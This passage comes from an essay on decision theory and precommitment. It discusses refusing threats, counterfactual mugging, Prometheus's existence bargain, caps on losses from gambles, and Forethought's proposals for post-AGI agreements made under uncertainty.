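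Threatening a whole group at once can be harder than threatening each member separately. Suppose a blackmailer demands money from each of ten relatives and will publish a family secret unless they all pay. If each relative independently has a 90% chance of paying, the chance that the other nine all pay is only 39%. Paying is then worthwhile for the tenth only if it costs her less than 39% of what she would lose from publication. The blackmailer avoids this problem if he has a separate secret about each relative, because he can then target only those who haven't committed to refuse.

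### Punishers who don't need a concession

Premise 2 is that a threatener makes a threat only because he expects a concession to make it worthwhile. Suppose a gang leader gains 20 if the target gives in and 5 if he punishes a refusal, because his men respect him for it. He gains either way, so he makes the threat whatever he expects the target to do, as do terrorists who want publicity. Baumann gives the mafia and school bullies as examples of people who may gain standing by carrying out threats, though he expects most threateners to lose by doing so.

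The target could try to make punishing it less rewarding. Retaliation by its allies would give the leader a reason to stay away only if it lowered his payoff by more than 5, and the retaliation might start a feud.

A person who would hurt the target even if he couldn't make a proposal is harder to classify. If he would stop in exchange for 10, his proposal counts as an offer under the no-proposal baseline, and the target should pay if it trusts him. If he would take the money and hurt the target anyway, the target should refuse to pay, though refusing won't prevent the harm.

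A policy of refusing might even attract punishment. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who gives followers of that theory only a choice between bad and worse options. A target could hide its policy from such a person, but a hidden policy wouldn't deter ordinary threateners.

### Mistakes and tests

A threatener may misread the target's policy, or a faulty device may issue a threat that nobody intended. The target refuses and suffers the punishment, even if the policy has worked on every other occasion. Whether Premise 6 holds, that failed deterrence does less harm than conceding, depends on how rare these mistakes are.

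Since the threatener loses 1 by punishing, he would also like to undo a mistaken threat. A delay before the punishment gives him time to withdraw the threat, but it also gives the target's friends time to raise the money. The target could instead promise to give in whenever a threat is an honest mistake that the threatener can't undo, but threateners would then have good reason to fake mistakes.

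Other threateners may want to test the policy. In the running example, someone who can threaten the target only once will try it if he sees more than a 1 in 21 chance of a concession. If a success would let him return ten more times, he might gain 220 in all while risking only 1, so any chance above 1 in 221 is enough. To deter him, the target has to make him more than 99.5% sure it will refuse. It could let outsiders inspect its binding device, or publicly refuse minor threats. But an inspection may reveal a weakness, and refusing minor threats may bring real punishments.

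### Losing a coin toss that has already happened

An agent may also face a terrible loss because a gamble that favoured it turned out badly. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) imagines a predictor, known to be honest, who has tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. You will never meet it again, and you will get nothing for paying.

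Before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth $4,950 on average. Nesov points out that if you had known about the deal then, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you hear of it only after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign one, so whether you pay depends entirely on how you reason.

Now suppose heads would bring you 1,000 and tails means a loss of 100. Before the toss, being willing to submit to the loss is worth 450, or 50 if the loss is 900. After tails, submitting brings only the loss, but an agent that follows the policy that looked best before the toss submits anyway.

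The same reasoning leads a target to refuse threats. In both cases, the agent accepts a loss because the policy looked best before it knew what would happen. However, a policy of refusing makes threats rarer, while being willing to pay on tails doesn't change the coin's odds. An agent could accept such losses only when its policy makes the situations that cause them less common. It would then refuse threats and also refuse to pay on tails.

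But that rule would stop it from keeping some useful promises. For example, the traveller wouldn't pay the desert driver, because a policy of paying makes it more likely that he will be at home owing her money. She would then leave him in the desert. An agent that relies on binding devices avoids the problem, because it can bind itself to refuse threats without committing itself to any coin tosses.

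One of Nesov's readers proposed an everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Some readers thought you should. Others pointed out that Bob may do you another favour, and that he might have handed over the prize even if he had known you wouldn't repay him.

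Another reader proposed a version with higher stakes. On heads, the predictor might have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence, but on tails it asks you to murder 15 people. One reply was that anyone who seems to be in this situation is more likely to have gone insane than to be in it. That is a good reason for caution about severe losses, though it doesn't settle what to do if the predictor is real.

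For example, con men might claim that a coin landed tails without tossing one. With a loss of 100, being willing to submit is worthwhile as long as at most about 82% of the people offering such deals are con men. With a loss of 900, the limit is about 5%. A reputation for submitting would also attract more con men.

There might also be a predictor that rewards people who would have refused to pay the first one. A commenter imagined one called "No-mega" that gives them the same prize. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 100, you should commit to paying only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the first predictor is below 9 in 29, or about 31%. If the loss is 900, the chance has to be below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

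An agent could also limit its exposure by honouring only tosses that happen after it adopts its policy. Suppose a predictor says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and that heads would have turned the sky green. Anyone who has seen a blue sky can already infer that paying brings no reward, so an agent that chooses its policy today gains nothing by agreeing to pay. The drawback is that the agent would have missed the prize if the coin had landed heads.

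### Existing only on terrible terms

Some imagined bargains begin before the agent exists. In *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a god called Prometheus looks through designs for people and creates only those he expects to leave $100 behind in a certain game, which you are now playing. A commenter, Aris Katsaris, proposed a much worse version, in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars.

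Suppose your life is worth 1,000 to you, mutilation would reduce that value by 900, and Prometheus judges people correctly 99.99% of the time. Judged from before your creation, a policy of choosing mutilation is worth about 100, because it almost guarantees that you will exist. A policy of taking the money gives you a one in 10,000 chance of existing, so it is worth about 0.1 plus a tiny fraction of the money's value. An agent that judges policies this way therefore mutilates itself, even though it already exists and nothing it does can change that. It would refuse only a fate that made its life worse than never having existed.

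Katsaris would take the million. He accepted that about 10,000 people would choose mutilation for every one like him, but said he already knew which kind he was. The essay mentions another way out. Some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed, so they have nothing to gain from Prometheus's bargain, even judged from before their creation. But this attitude doesn't help with the coin toss, where the prize would go to someone who already exists.

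The essay then asks whether evolution offers everyone a similar bargain, since people exist because their ancestors had children, and invites readers to refute the idea. One reply was that evolution doesn't predict what anyone will choose, so your ancestors had children whether or not you do. Parents can sometimes predict how a child will turn out, and the essay's author thought some real cases might be as unpleasant as the one Katsaris described. The author also noticed that the argument could apply to an AI that exists only because its creators expected it to do what they intended.

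Policy-based reasoning doesn't recommend accepting every terrible fate. Suppose you wake up in 2100, and a reliable predictor hands you a button. Pressing it will cause you and your friends to be slowly tortured to death. The predictor explains that either humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, it would have woken you without giving you a button.

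Pressing the button has no influence on what happened to humanity, though it seems to make it almost certain that humanity has flourished if you reason only from the fact that you have the button. Your policy affects only whether you get the button in the good future or the bad one. Pressing it gains nothing, so a policy-based agent doesn't press it, just as it refuses to pay after receiving the letter about termites.

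### Capping the loss

An agent could accept gambles like the coin toss only if the possible loss is below some cap. With a cap of 500, it accepts the deal with a possible loss of 100, which has an expected gain of 450, and rejects the one with a possible loss of 900, which has an expected gain of 50. Suppose the prize is always 1,000 and the losses on offer are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. The table shows how much of the total expected gain different caps preserve.

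| Largest loss accepted | Share of the expected gain kept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19% |
| 250 | 44% |
| 500 | 75% |
| 750 | 94% |

A cap of 500 halves the worst possible loss and gives up only a quarter of the gain, because the deals it excludes are the least valuable. A few con men could also make these deals worthless. But when prizes vary, a fixed cap can exclude very valuable deals. An agent with a cap of 500 has to reject a deal worth almost 500,000 if it has a prize of 1,000,000 and a possible loss of 501.

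The cap also has to apply to all the agent's deals together. Otherwise someone could divide a loss of 900 into nine losses of 100 that all depend on the same toss. An agent that has reached the cap has to turn down good deals until it is willing to risk more.

The agent can cap its losses from gambles without inviting worse proposals, but the same cap would ruin a policy of refusing threats. If the agent gave in whenever the punishment was above 500, a threatener would threaten 501. Someone offering a coin toss, by contrast, gains nothing by raising the loss above the cap, because the agent will turn the deal down.

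### Agreements about an unknown future

Insurance is an ordinary deal of this kind, since both sides have to sign before they know whether the house will burn down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers similar agreements about the world after an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. It argues that some of these deals can only be made early, because once the outcome is known, the winner has no reason to agree.

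In one example, the United States and China each have an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources while the other gets 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each gets 5,000. The surplus from an agreement is 98% of the resources when the odds are even, but falls below 9% when one side has a 99% chance of winning.

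A side that has won is in much the same position as the person whose coin landed tails. Keeping the agreement means giving up half of what it has for nothing in return. Forethought suggests that each side might install AI systems that would enforce the agreement even against the side that built them, but is unsure whether any such arrangement would work. A reader of Forethought's shorter essay, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken agreements of this kind.

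For deals between individuals, Forethought worries that people may sign away a fortune before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and limiting how much of their future resources they can stake, perhaps to 10%.

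How much people lose under a 10% cap depends on why they want the deal. If the two countries were under this cap, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would have 1,001. Each would value that prospect as much as a guaranteed 3,000. This is less than the 5,000 from an equal split but far more than the 100 without a deal, because the first thousand units matter most to whoever loses.

The cap loses much more value in another of Forethought's examples. Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10% chance that all units will do 100 times as much good as usual by Ava's moral standards. Ben doesn't care about this. If he sells her all his claims on that outcome for 6 of her units in the more likely outcome, the expected good she can do rises from 545 to about 1,040. If he can sell only a tenth of his claims, at the same price per claim, it rises to about 594.

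Forethought also proposes cancelling a deal if someone seriously misjudged its terms given what was knowable at the time. Someone who understood a coin toss and lost it would still be bound by the deal, even if they regretted the result. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or extreme unfairness, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought thinks AI could help judges apply a broader standard, or that the parties could agree in advance to let a future model decide. However, losers will always have a reason to say they misunderstood, and if too many of them get out of their deals, others will be less willing to make deals with them.

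### What further precommitment could do

Further precommitment can help most where the agent controls its own exposure, and least where the other side would act the same way whatever the agent's policy. The ranking below follows that order.

| Deal | Premise that fails | What further precommitment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles on an unknown outcome | None, because the deal is an offer | Limit the total loss before the outcome is settled |
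| Small steps and demands sent through agents | 1, or 5 if the rule is already fixed | Treat linked demands as one and refuse whoever is behind them |
| Threats made to test the policy | 6, if tests are common | Make the refusal easier to verify |
| Threats against people who have made no commitment | 3, for those people | Bring them into the commitment, if they agree |
| Exploitative rescue | None, because the deal is an offer | Limit the price, at the risk of getting no rescue |
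| Threats disguised as warnings | 1 | Very little, since refusing more firmly makes mistakes about real warnings more costly |
| Threats carried out by mistake | 6, if mistakes are common | Almost nothing, beyond arranging a delay |
| Punishers who want to do harm | 2 | Nothing, and a visible policy may attract them |

Gambles come first only because an agent can decide in advance which ones to honour. An agent that has no cap and judges its policies from before the toss will still accept a loss of 900 when it learns the coin landed tails.
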